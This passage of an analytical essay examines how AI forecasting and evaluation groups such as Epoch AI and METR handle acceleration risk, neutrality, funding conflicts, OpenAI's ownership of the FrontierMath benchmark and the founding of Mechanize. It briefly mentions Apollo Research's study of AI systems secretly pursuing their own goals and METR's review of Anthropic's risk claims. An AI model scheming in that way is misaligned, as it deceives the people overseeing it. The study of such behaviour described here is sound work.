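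Giving every actor a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic estimate would decide and good projects would happen too rarely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that even a general habit of deferring to the group would do harm, because people such as Harriet Tubman did great good by defying those around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor conformity. But a funder making a decision about AI measurement can consult people who mostly share its goals, so disobeying an unjust law is a poor comparison.

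### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to invite proposals for better measurements and forecasts of what language models could do. She told the people she consulted that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits were larger. She mainly wanted to find out whether going ahead would be an example of the curse.

Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied. She asked whether the program would be positive or negative overall, leaving aside what else the money could do:

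| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The respondents were less comfortable than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Habryka, who leaned positive, said it depended on what the money paid for. He thought training a leading model on a wide range of games for $5 million would be bad, but smaller experiments under about $1 million were probably good. Jonathan Uesato, who answered "positive", was even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities, because they would do less to advance AI in general.

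The 17 people who didn't reply couldn't have changed the result, because 25 of the 47 would still have been in favor even if all 17 had been opposed.

A more serious weakness is that Cotra picked those 47 herself, though she tried to include academics, laboratory staff, policy experts and people from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. They knew that a major funder of their field wanted to run the program, and the survey wasn't anonymous. One reader complained that an independent party should have conducted the survey. Those who replied included Muehlhauser, who worked for the same funder, and Christiano, who was married to Cotra. She disclosed the marriage and said that ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money because of it.

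These connections make the respondents more likely to share the same errors, and a vote helps least when voters do. Most rated their own views as highly independent, but people are poor judges of how much their friends and funders influence them. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the opinion of her professional community, but much weaker evidence that the community was right.

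A later poll of experts, *Expert Survey* (2025), ranked capability forecasting as the most promising of the research areas it covered, and six of the top ten were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. This gives Cotra only limited support, because the ranking multiplied importance by tractability and didn't subtract anything for acceleration. A better check would have an outside pollster repeat her question, collect answers anonymously, and ask separately about headline results and detailed explanations.

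ARC Evals gave more weight to minority objections than Cotra's survey required. In August 2023, it thought that publishing a fuller account of its tests would probably reduce risk and that most of the relevant people would approve. But it left out complete transcripts and detailed descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses because some reviewers had serious concerns.

In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, ARC Evals set itself the standard of imposing risks only if they were small compared with those from AI developers and brought "commensurate benefits". The requirement for benefits is the harder test. The comparison with developers is too easy to pass, since almost anything a small nonprofit does looks safe beside building the most powerful models.

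### Soares's doubt

Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the four people who told Cotra they had no idea whether the program was good. He agreed that people need to see what AI can do, but wrote that he didn't think "we have any workable plan" for reacting once AI became dangerous. He also thought evaluations might give people a false sense of security. He preferred to put hard limits on the current kind of AI immediately. He could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce those limits, but didn't expect anyone to use them that way.

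His objection damages the case for measurement more than a dispute about the clawback does. If nobody can act on a warning, the benefit is close to zero, and even slight acceleration makes publication a net loss. Being unable to act also reduces the value of later time, since days spent with powerful AI are worth more only to people who know what to do with them.

The main reply is that if-then commitments are such a plan. Open Philanthropy points out that people with different beliefs about AI progress can support them, because nobody has to act until AI reaches the stated capability. Soares could answer that a commitment isn't a workable plan if whoever made it can rewrite it.

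Anthropic may soon provide a test of Soares's pessimism. Cotra now works on risk assessment at METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, she wrote that, from her reading of METR's November study, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's if-then commitments. McCandlish said that Anthropic would report its standing against the policy and announce new safety and security measures. If those measures are burdensome and Anthropic adopts them because of the threshold, Soares was too pessimistic about at least one company. If Anthropic redefines the threshold or announces only what it had already planned, his doubt will look well founded.

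## Choosing between neutrality and a safety mission

Christiano, Cotra and Soares all considered faster AI progress a downside, though they disagreed about its size. Epoch AI takes no position on whether it is a downside, and calls this neutrality. People also call an organization neutral if it promises not to recommend or lobby for policies, or if it promises to report findings without adjusting them to suit anyone.

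An organization can keep any one of these promises without keeping the others. A group could campaign for a law that makes developers disclose their training compute without having an opinion on whether AI should advance faster. A consultancy could stay out of politics and still show each client the most flattering chart. Kokotajlo wants governments to act urgently, but within months of publishing *AI 2027* he moved his forecast for AGI later, which made his case less urgent.

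Epoch AI's promise to make no policy recommendations is the hardest to apply. It says it might still point out, for example, that a compute threshold must rise to keep covering only a few developers. Sevilla, Erben and colleagues went further in a study and recommended raising the EU's threshold. That didn't necessarily break the rule, because Epoch AI encourages its staff to give personal opinions. But an official who read the study could easily have taken the recommendation for Epoch AI's view.

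*Controversy matters*, a study of how the public sees scientists who advocate, mentions Simon Donner's scale from science to advocacy, which ranks statements by how much value judgment they contain. "The threshold must rise if you want to cover few developers" is closer to the science end than "raise the threshold", although both could lead a regulator to do the same thing.

### Four stated missions

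| Organization | Stated purpose | Policy | View of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Improve society's understanding of where AI is going | No recommendations as an organization | Neutral |
| METR | Publish evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes" | Designed an approach to safeguards that many developers built on | Could bring enormous good or enormous harm |
| AI Futures Project | "Help make AGI go well" | Recommends a detailed plan to the US government | Wants superintelligence delayed |
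| Artificial Analysis | Help users choose AI technology and understand the field | None stated | None stated |

METR's mission is narrower than opposing AI. As METR points out, most people don't want to lose control of AI, including many who hope for rapid progress. METR can therefore oppose that outcome without taking a position on how fast AI should advance.

The AI Futures Project has moved furthest from pure forecasting. *AI 2040* introduces the group's plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan's lead author, Thomas Larsen, previously founded an advocacy organization.

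Artificial Analysis' *FAQ* doesn't mention safety or policy. The company calls itself independent, which is a claim about how it measures AI. That may be all a buyer comparing two models needs. The other three organizations also promise honest or impartial work in some form. No organization would admit to tailoring its findings, so readers have to judge this promise by what an organization publishes when the results are awkward.

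### Reasons to stay neutral

A regulator who wants strict rules and an investor who wants none can both use Epoch AI's count of large models without worrying that it comes from the other side. A group with a cause is easier to attack. *Merchants of doubt*, a mathematical model of lobbying, examines how industry can cast doubt on a nonprofit's scientific information by suggesting to policymakers that the nonprofit is a "noncredible radical". An AI company that disliked METR's results could try the same tactic.

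People guess at an organization's motives even when it doesn't state them. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Even if Epoch AI avoided every policy debate, some readers might still suspect it of working for AI labs or for people who fear them.

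Neutrality should also make it easier to publish unwelcome results. An organization that raises money by warning that AI is becoming dangerous would find it awkward to report that AI is less useful than people thought. But METR published such a finding when its trial showed that AI slowed programmers down, so a safety mission evidently doesn't prevent honest reporting. Neutral organizations can also have awkward results to report, such as evidence that their benchmark helped a developer.

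The argument from staff disagreement is stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left to help start Mechanize. They could build the same datasets at Epoch AI because neither had to accept the other's view of what to do about AI. An organization with an official view would have found it harder to keep both.

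But the staff's disagreement doesn't make the effect of their work zero. Suppose half of them think each day of acceleration does 1 point of good, the other half think it does 10 points of harm, and each half is equally likely to be right. The expected result is 4.5 points of harm for each day of acceleration. An organization that ignores acceleration when it chooses projects treats that figure as zero, which is correct only if the possible good and harm balance. If the numbers were reversed, the organization would have a reason to prefer projects that speed up AI.

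A weakness of Epoch AI's rule for choosing projects is that it allows any project meant mainly for public understanding, however much that project speeds up AI. An organization with no view on how fast AI should advance could also turn down any project likely to change the pace greatly in either direction.

### Reasons to adopt a safety mission

A safety mission gives staff grounds for refusing work. A METR employee who thinks a release would do more to help developers than to warn the public can argue that the release would defeat METR's purpose. An Epoch AI employee with the same worry has to argue that the project isn't mainly about public understanding, and that claim may be plainly false.

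But having a safety mission doesn't make it clear which projects are harmful. Most of the people Cotra surveyed shared her concern about AI risk, and many of them still felt torn about her program. METR has a safety mission and still published the chart that Sequoia Capital used to encourage start-up founders, and METR may well have been right to publish it. People can also consider harm without a formal mission. In the discussion of Epoch's launch in 2022, a team member recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly because it might not want to draw attention to the topic.

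Supporters of a safety mission also argue that it lets donors know what they are paying for. But a goal such as making AGI go well could justify forecasting, lobbying or training officials, so donors know the aim but not the kind of work. The AI Futures Project has now tried forecasting and planning, and says it isn't sure what it will do next. Epoch AI's donors, by contrast, can predict the kind of work it will do, but not whether that work will speed up AI.

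The most serious objection to a safety mission is that it can lead people to suspect motivated reasoning. When METR reports that a model is hard to control, a skeptic may conclude that METR found what it was looking for. Researchers have tested how much damage such suspicion does, mostly in environmental science.

### Experiments on values and trust

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) showed 494 Americans the last slide of an invented scientist's talk on whether BPA, a chemical in plastics, harms people's health. In some versions of the slide, the scientist said he put public health or economic growth first, and in others he didn't mention his values. Participants then rated their trust in him on a scale from 1 to 7.

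The table shows results for participants who themselves put public health first. Each number is the change in trust compared with trust in a scientist who reached the same conclusion without mentioning values.

| Scientist's stated priority | Concludes BPA is harmless | Concludes BPA is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.19 (could be chance) | −0.92 |
| Economic growth | −1.64 | −0.67 |

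Stating a priority reduced trust more when the conclusion matched it. The scientist who said he cared about public health and found a danger lost almost a point of trust, even among people who agreed with him. If the same pattern holds in AI, METR will lose trust because of its mission when it issues a warning, but little or none when it reports something reassuring, like the result of the programmer trial.

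That loss of trust may be acceptable. Across the whole sample, participants trusted a scientist who found BPA harmful 1.33 points more than one who found it harmless, so a scientist who gave a warning started with more trust. In a second experiment, where the scientist recommended a policy, mentioning public health had no clear effect on overall trust. But no group in either experiment trusted the scientist more for stating his values. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and Elliott and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

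Open advocacy has done better in some other studies. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* describes a survey experiment in which most of the 1,235 American participants didn't find an invented climate scientist less credible after he called for specific policies. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch people an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which a professor told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own.

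Readers found the advocate slightly more credible overall than the neutral author, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. Those who worried least about climate change tended to trust the neutral author more, though this effect was small. The advocate's version was also longer and much more personal, so the two versions differed in more than advocacy.

Garden tiles are hardly controversial. According to van Sebille and colleagues, the American experiment found that credibility could fall when the scientist advocated nuclear power. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked 4,000 Americans to rate invented academics with various political leanings. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible, and stronger political posts reduced credibility more. In Washington, calling for a pause in AI is much closer to advocating nuclear power or posting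 about party politics than to discussing garden tiles.

These experiments mostly tested how members of the public judge individual scientists, but METR and Epoch AI also need to convince officials. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter* describes research on government policy staff, many of whom seemed to think that most think-tank research lacks credibility. The source affected their judgment regardless of the content, and they especially doubted sources they considered ideological.

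In a nationwide randomized trial in Spain, several organizations, including two think tanks with opposite ideologies, sent some local policymakers the same research about a cheap and effective policy. Adoption was more than 65% higher among policymakers whose sender shared their ideology than among those who received nothing. Research from a sender with the opposite ideology had no effect. An AI group that joins one political camp may therefore become more persuasive there but lose its influence in the other. That is a bad tradeoff in the US Senate, where safety legislation would need votes from both parties to survive a veto.

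The timing of a declaration may matter too. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier work in which a scientist's persuasive language reduced trust because people hadn't expected it from him, but not when he was open about his motives. This doesn't fit well with the BPA results, but it suggests that an organization planning to advocate should say so at the start, before it builds a reputation for neutrality.

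### Two public bodies that don't recommend policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Massey University notes that the IPCC carefully writes its reports to be "policy relevant" but leaves the choice of policy to governments. It still studies a danger, and nobody expects it to be indifferent to whether the climate becomes unlivable. METR could adopt the same rule about policy without changing its mission.

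The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost and doesn't recommend passing or rejecting them. It can stay neutral more easily than Epoch AI, because Congress supplies many of its questions and both parties want the answers. Epoch AI chooses most of its own questions, and that choice involves values even if it answers every question scrupulously. Ten accurate charts on the falling cost of AI and none on accidents would still give a slanted picture. A neutral organization could reduce this problem by letting a panel of people who disagree about AI choose some of its projects.

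### Was Epoch AI ever a safety organization?

When former Epoch AI staff launched Mechanize in 2025, some people who work on AI risk complained that employees of a safety organization had left to speed up AI. Others questioned whether Epoch AI had ever been a safety organization.

Epoch's founding documents mostly support those who doubt that it began with a safety mission. In its launch announcement, Epoch said it wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. It hoped to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, but didn't promise to make AI safer. In its first impact report, in February 2023, Epoch said it wanted to "enable better governance" and study which levers could influence AI progress. That sounds more like a safety mission, although people can use such levers to speed up progress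 as well as slow it down.

The complaint still had some basis. Epoch AI worked closely with Open Philanthropy and looked for donors and staff among effective altruists, many of whom fear AI. Sevilla said during the dispute that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He favored faster development on balance, but stressed that his colleagues held a range of views.

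Epoch AI doesn't seem to have broken a public promise, but its early supporters had understandable reasons to expect more caution than it later showed. Sevilla's change of mind isn't evidence of bad faith either, because an organization that investigates whether AI is dangerous has to let its staff conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought.

### What donors are owed when views change

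One participant in the dispute suggested asking whether donors would have paid for several years of work if they had known how the organization's views would change. If not, the organization might owe them whatever it hadn't yet spent. For example, if a donor gives $3 million for three years of work and the organization changes direction after one, it might owe about $2 million. The question applied to Epoch AI, which in early 2023 was raising money to last until September 2025. The counterargument is that Epoch AI's donors paid for data and forecasts, and received them.

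What an organization owes its donors should depend on what has changed. If a director becomes less worried about AI but the organization goes on publishing the same data by the same methods, donors are still getting what they paid for. They have a stronger complaint if it starts accepting work it had told them it would refuse. In that case, it should tell them promptly and offer to return the unspent money or pass it to a group that still has the original purpose.

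The AI Futures Project left less room for this kind of dispute. In its 2025 appeal, it told donors that they were making "a bet on our team" and not on particular activities. It also listed possible projects with probabilities, and gave a policy playbook for the US government a 50–75% chance of becoming a priority, so anyone who donated on those terms had fair warning of *AI 2040*.

Epoch AI's recent donors also had public notice of its neutrality. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $646,000 in 2026, after Sevilla had published his statement of neutrality. The fund also supports METR and the AI Futures Project, so it pays for neutral data, evidence of danger and advocacy from three separate organizations and doesn't need any one of them to provide all three.

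Written grant terms would help when a donor cares about the organization's mission. They could state its purpose, list the kinds of projects it will refuse, and specify what happens to unspent money if either changes. They shouldn't mention findings, because a donor who can ask for a refund after an unwelcome result can discourage the organization from reporting another.

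## Deciding whose money to take and who owns the benchmark

Grant terms can protect a donor who cares about an organization's purpose. When the money comes from an AI company, the organization needs protection too, because the company may want to own the work, see the answers or keep the arrangement secret. OpenAI got all three when it paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

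Nat Friedman, one of the first backers of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, reportedly for about $300 to $1,000 each.

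Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't get permission in time, so it announced the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. OpenAI gave permission shortly before presenting its o3 model on December 20. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

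In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized, and Epoch AI published the main terms:

- OpenAI owned all 300 problems.
- OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems. For those, it would receive only the questions.
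- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

Besiroglu described the holdout set as a safeguard that let Epoch AI check models independently, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the organization was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

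Besiroglu's explanation for the secrecy was also incomplete. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Epoch AI was "contractually limited" in what it could say. Epoch AI later clarified that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name and access secret, and Besiroglu did say that some of the mathematicians had heard about laboratory funding. But in that case Epoch AI could have told all of them before they wrote any problems.

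### Who the deal harmed

Epoch AI has admitted that many contributors didn't know the details. Six of them told Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics, that they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Six people out of more than 60 is too small a sample to show how many would have refused. Still, a mathematician who thought she was helping to warn the public about dangerous AI had an obvious reason to care who would get her problems. One who only wanted a fair price might have charged OpenAI more than she charged a nonprofit.

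The deal also made o3's score hard to trust. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI skeptic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of designing its presentation to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. The company hadn't answered a similar question from Meyer when he published his article.

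A developer that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still inflate its score by choosing between versions of a model. Suppose OpenAI had 20 versions, each with a true ability of 25%, and tested them all on 300 problems. If luck affected each problem independently, the best of the 20 would score almost 30% on average. A company that released that version and quoted its score would overstate the model's ability by nearly five points. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, and five points would explain little of a jump from 2% to 25%.

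OpenAI's rivals had less access. Epoch AI's list of clients includes xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Google DeepMind, for testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. So other developers can get FrontierMath scores, but they can't study the answers. This inequality is documented, but nobody has shown that it changed any company's position in the market. Giving the answers to every developer or to none would be fairer, but anyone worried about acceleration has reason to prefer none, because sharing them with everyone would help several laboratories instead of one.

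Finally, FrontierMath may have helped OpenAI's research. This is the harm most relevant to acceleration, and full disclosure wouldn't have prevented it. A developer that has the questions and answers can use them to guide hundreds of small experiments, while one that has to send finished models to Epoch AI learns only how good those models are.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because OpenAI presented o3 only six weeks after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. But his denial doesn't cover later models, and outsiders can't check it. Still, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems for its own use, and overall AI progress showed no jump comparable to the rise in FrontierMath scores. These points suggest that any help OpenAI got from the data was small, but the evidence for this is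 much weaker than the evidence that Epoch AI failed its contributors.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information unprompted. It has kept at least part of that promise. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

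The promise covers disclosure but doesn't rule out another deal on the same terms. Epoch AI calls it "typical of commissioned work" for the client to own the result. That is true of a consultant's report, which only the client has to trust, but a benchmark is useful only if other people believe the client has no unfair advantage on it.

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, where the holdout set of 20 was about 42% of the scored problems, compared with 17% of the original 300. But the number of problems matters too. If a model's true ability were 25% on both the problems its developer had seen and those it hadn't, luck alone could easily produce a 13-point gap in scores between the original 250 seen and 50 unseen problems. With Tier 4's 28 and 20, the gap could reach 25 points. Detecting an unfair advantage of five points would take nearly 600 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath has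 ever had in total.

The original holdout had another weakness. OpenAI was to receive the 50 questions, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Any developer whose models take a test on its own computers can do the same.

Wrong answers turned out to be a bigger problem for the scores. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12:

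| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. People who had relied on FrontierMath before the audit had therefore underestimated how much mathematics AI could do, though they were mostly right about which models were better.

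The errors probably lasted longer because the problems were secret. As with any private benchmark, publishing the problems would have let more mathematicians check them, but it would also have let developers train on them. OpenAI's ownership made outside review harder, because Epoch AI needed written permission to show reviewers the answers. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI, so OpenAI seems to have paid for at least some of the checking, which gives it a chance to influence which answers count as wrong. The stable rankings are mild evidence that OpenAI didn't use that chance to favor its own models.

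Epoch AI has also started a benchmark of unsolved problems, which has no answer key for anyone to own or leak, or to contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can check any proposed solution. But developers also need automatic checking for reinforcement learning, so the design protects the scores better than it protects against acceleration. Epoch AI lists work on a "verifier" for the new benchmark as another 2026 project for OpenAI. Before agreeing to a project like that, an organization should settle who may run the verifier and how often.

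### Taking laboratory money and refusing it

Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more and names its larger clients, who have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it looks for partners whose decisions affect the course of AI, gives priority to projects it can publish, and considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. The preference for influential partners favors leading laboratories, although Epoch AI says it especially wants to work with governments.

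By October 2026, Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI $47.8 million, about 96% of all the donations for which Epoch AI publishes an amount. Readers can't calculate OpenAI's share of Epoch AI's income, because Epoch AI names its clients without saying what they paid. A laboratory that provides 30% of an organization's income is much harder to refuse than one that provides 2%, because losing its money could put people's jobs at risk. Epoch AI could let readers judge this risk by publishing each developer's share of its yearly income, even if individual prices have to stay confidential.

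Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains will give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, and it probably creates little direct incentive to make reports more optimistic. If Epoch AI owned $3 million of these shares and an optimistic report raised their price by 0.1%, it would gain $3,000, which is trivial beside its grants. The damage to its reputation could matter more, because skeptics can point out that an organization forecasting an AI boom would profit from one. Epoch AI could answer most of that criticism by publishing the size of the investment and refusing to trade in the weeks before a major report.

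METR doesn't take money from AI companies, and it says it can't accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. It relies on other donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. In an undated fundraising appeal, METR described a looser rule that allowed gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule is much easier for outsiders to understand, and METR doesn't have to decide who counts as senior.

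METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, when it assesses companies, disclosing any that remain. Some remain because METR depends on developers for free use of their models and for early access. METR's *Featured Research* page labels each risk assessment as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of the 22 listed, 19 are partnerships, and the other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If the leading American companies withdrew their cooperation, METR could still test their released models, but it would lose much of the information that makes its assessments valuable.

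A company can use this dependence to control what METR publishes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because people would have noticed if no review appeared.

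Anthropic didn't use the veto or make any redactions, even though the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. METR pointed out that this range was far too wide to rule out a serious danger. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

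Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn started after leaving Epoch AI, defends the opposite policy on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. This is reasonable, because charities otherwise pay for work that rich companies need. But an evaluator that depends on fees may hesitate to publish a finding that would lose it a client. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator. Charities would then not have to pay, and a company could not reward a lenient report.

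### Contract terms to insist on

An organization that does accept a developer's money for a benchmark or an evaluation should get these terms in writing:

1. Contributors find out who is paying, and what the sponsor will see, before they start work. The public finds out when the benchmark appears, and the organization delays the announcement if the sponsor hasn't agreed by then.
2. The organization owns the problems and can correct them or show them to reviewers without asking permission.
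3. No developer receives the answers. The sponsor submits models for scoring, up to a fixed number a year.
4. The holdout set is ready before the sponsor announces any score.
5. The sponsor promises not to train on the problems, commission close copies of them, or use the scores to choose between versions of a model.
6. The sponsor can remove specified secrets from a report but can't block its publication.
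7. The price includes a later check of the answers by reviewers whom the sponsor doesn't choose.

Keeping the answers from every developer does the most to limit acceleration. After Epoch AI's apology, commenters urged it to get a written version of OpenAI's promise about training, but one contributor replied that this wouldn't be very reassuring because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise. A written promise is still better than a verbal one, since a whistleblower could expose a breach and Epoch AI could sue. But a developer that never receives the answers has much less to misuse. The yearly limit on scoring also matters, because unlimited scoring would let the sponsor use the scores to guide its experiments without ever seeing an answer.

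A sponsor may refuse these terms, or offer less money, because access to the problems is part of what it wants to buy. Epoch AI approached other funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI, so turning OpenAI down might have meant a smaller or later FrontierMath, or none. One very rough outside estimate, based partly on Epoch AI's job advertisements, is that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. At $2 million, paying for it without OpenAI would have used almost half of the $4.1 million that Coefficient Giving donated in April 2024.

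Refusing the laboratories' money hurts METR mainly in hiring, because both compete for researchers who understand the latest safety work. In its fundraising appeal, METR said that a shortage of excellent new researchers and engineers was the main limit on its work, and that its recruiting depended partly on how much it could raise while AI companies' pay was soaring. When a candidate joins a laboratory instead, METR has one fewer person to check what the laboratories do, and that candidate may help build AI.

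Epoch AI has the money to be much firmer about funding and ownership than it was in 2024. A $2 million benchmark would use less than a tenth of the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave it in October 2026. Relying on that grant would make Epoch more dependent on one donor, but Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so it has no benchmark score to improve.

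## Preparing for staff who leave to build AI

A laboratory that can't buy a benchmark can still hire people who know how to write one, or buy from a company they start. Three people from Epoch AI announced such a company in April 2025, three months after the dispute over FrontierMath's funding.

### Why three forecasters founded Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, said their company, Mechanize, would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu had been Epoch AI's associate director, and Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil had been researchers there. Sevilla later wrote that four employees, including Besiroglu, had left to create the company. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch AI when the company was announced, but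 that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

The founders' reasons were mainly economic. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work, and much less from "geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that make brilliant discoveries. The models of the time couldn't do ordinary work because they were unreliable and struggled with long documents and long plans. The founders thought models could improve by practicing in realistic simulations of jobs. They put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and called the market "absurdly large". They also expected full automation to bring explosive growth and much higher living standards, and wanted that to happen as soon as possible.

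On this view, delay is harmful because some people will die before they can benefit. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch AI, has similarly said that his older relatives' health might depend on whether explosive growth comes in ten years or twenty.

The founders also doubted the usual case for AI risk. A commenter who partly shared their outlook, and had listened to several hours of podcasts with them, concluded that they expected AI to matter enormously within a few decades and thought worries about controlling it were overrated. One of Mechanize's investors wrote that Barnett, and to a lesser extent the other two founders, had engaged with the arguments about risk more than most people. The investor was far more worried about the "geniuses" than about AI that does useful everyday jobs.

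That distinction is hard to maintain for Mechanize's product, because the company started with software engineering. AI companies employ many software engineers, and a model that can do their work can help build the next model. A critic on the same forum argued more generally that nobody could automate the whole economy without speeding up the race to superhuman AI researchers.

In response to worries about jobs, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in "complementary roles that AI cannot perform". But if Mechanize fully achieved its goal, no such roles would be left. He added that people also receive rents, dividends and government welfare, but those who don't own property or shares would depend on governments to share the gains.

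### The argument over the departures

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded to the announcement by telling Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another X user took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been contributing to the development of leading models.

The critics' argument is about money and trust. They say that donors who feared AI paid for several years in which the founders learned to measure it and became known for doing so, and that the founders then used both the skill and the reputation to speed AI up. One commenter raised what amounts to the unilateralist's curse applied to careers, asking whether people who benefit from safety funding have some duty not to act alone in ways that most informed people in that community think harmful.

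The founders' defenders replied that they had never hidden their opinions. Before the announcement, Barnett and Erdil had recorded a long podcast debate, and the same listener thought its last hour came close to mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk. Epoch AI had never promised that its staff would agree, and while some alumni left to build AI, others went into AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, for example, studies how AI systems might secretly pursue their own goals, known as scheming, and how to control such systems.

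A donor can still lose out when nobody has broken a promise, and the founding of Apollo Research doesn't make up for the founding of Mechanize. Judging whether Epoch AI's alumni have done net harm would require estimating what each of them would have done if they hadn't worked there. Besiroglu might have joined an AI lab years earlier, and Hobbhahn might have started a safety organization anyway.

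Epoch AI claims in its mission statement that better-informed people make better decisions on average. One reader objected that three of its own staff, who knew far more than most people, had just made "an incredibly bad decision" in leaving to found an AI company. Three people can't refute a claim about averages, and they may have reasoned well from values or predictions that the reader rejects. But they are an example of how good information about AI can lead someone to build it faster.

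### What Mechanize has sold

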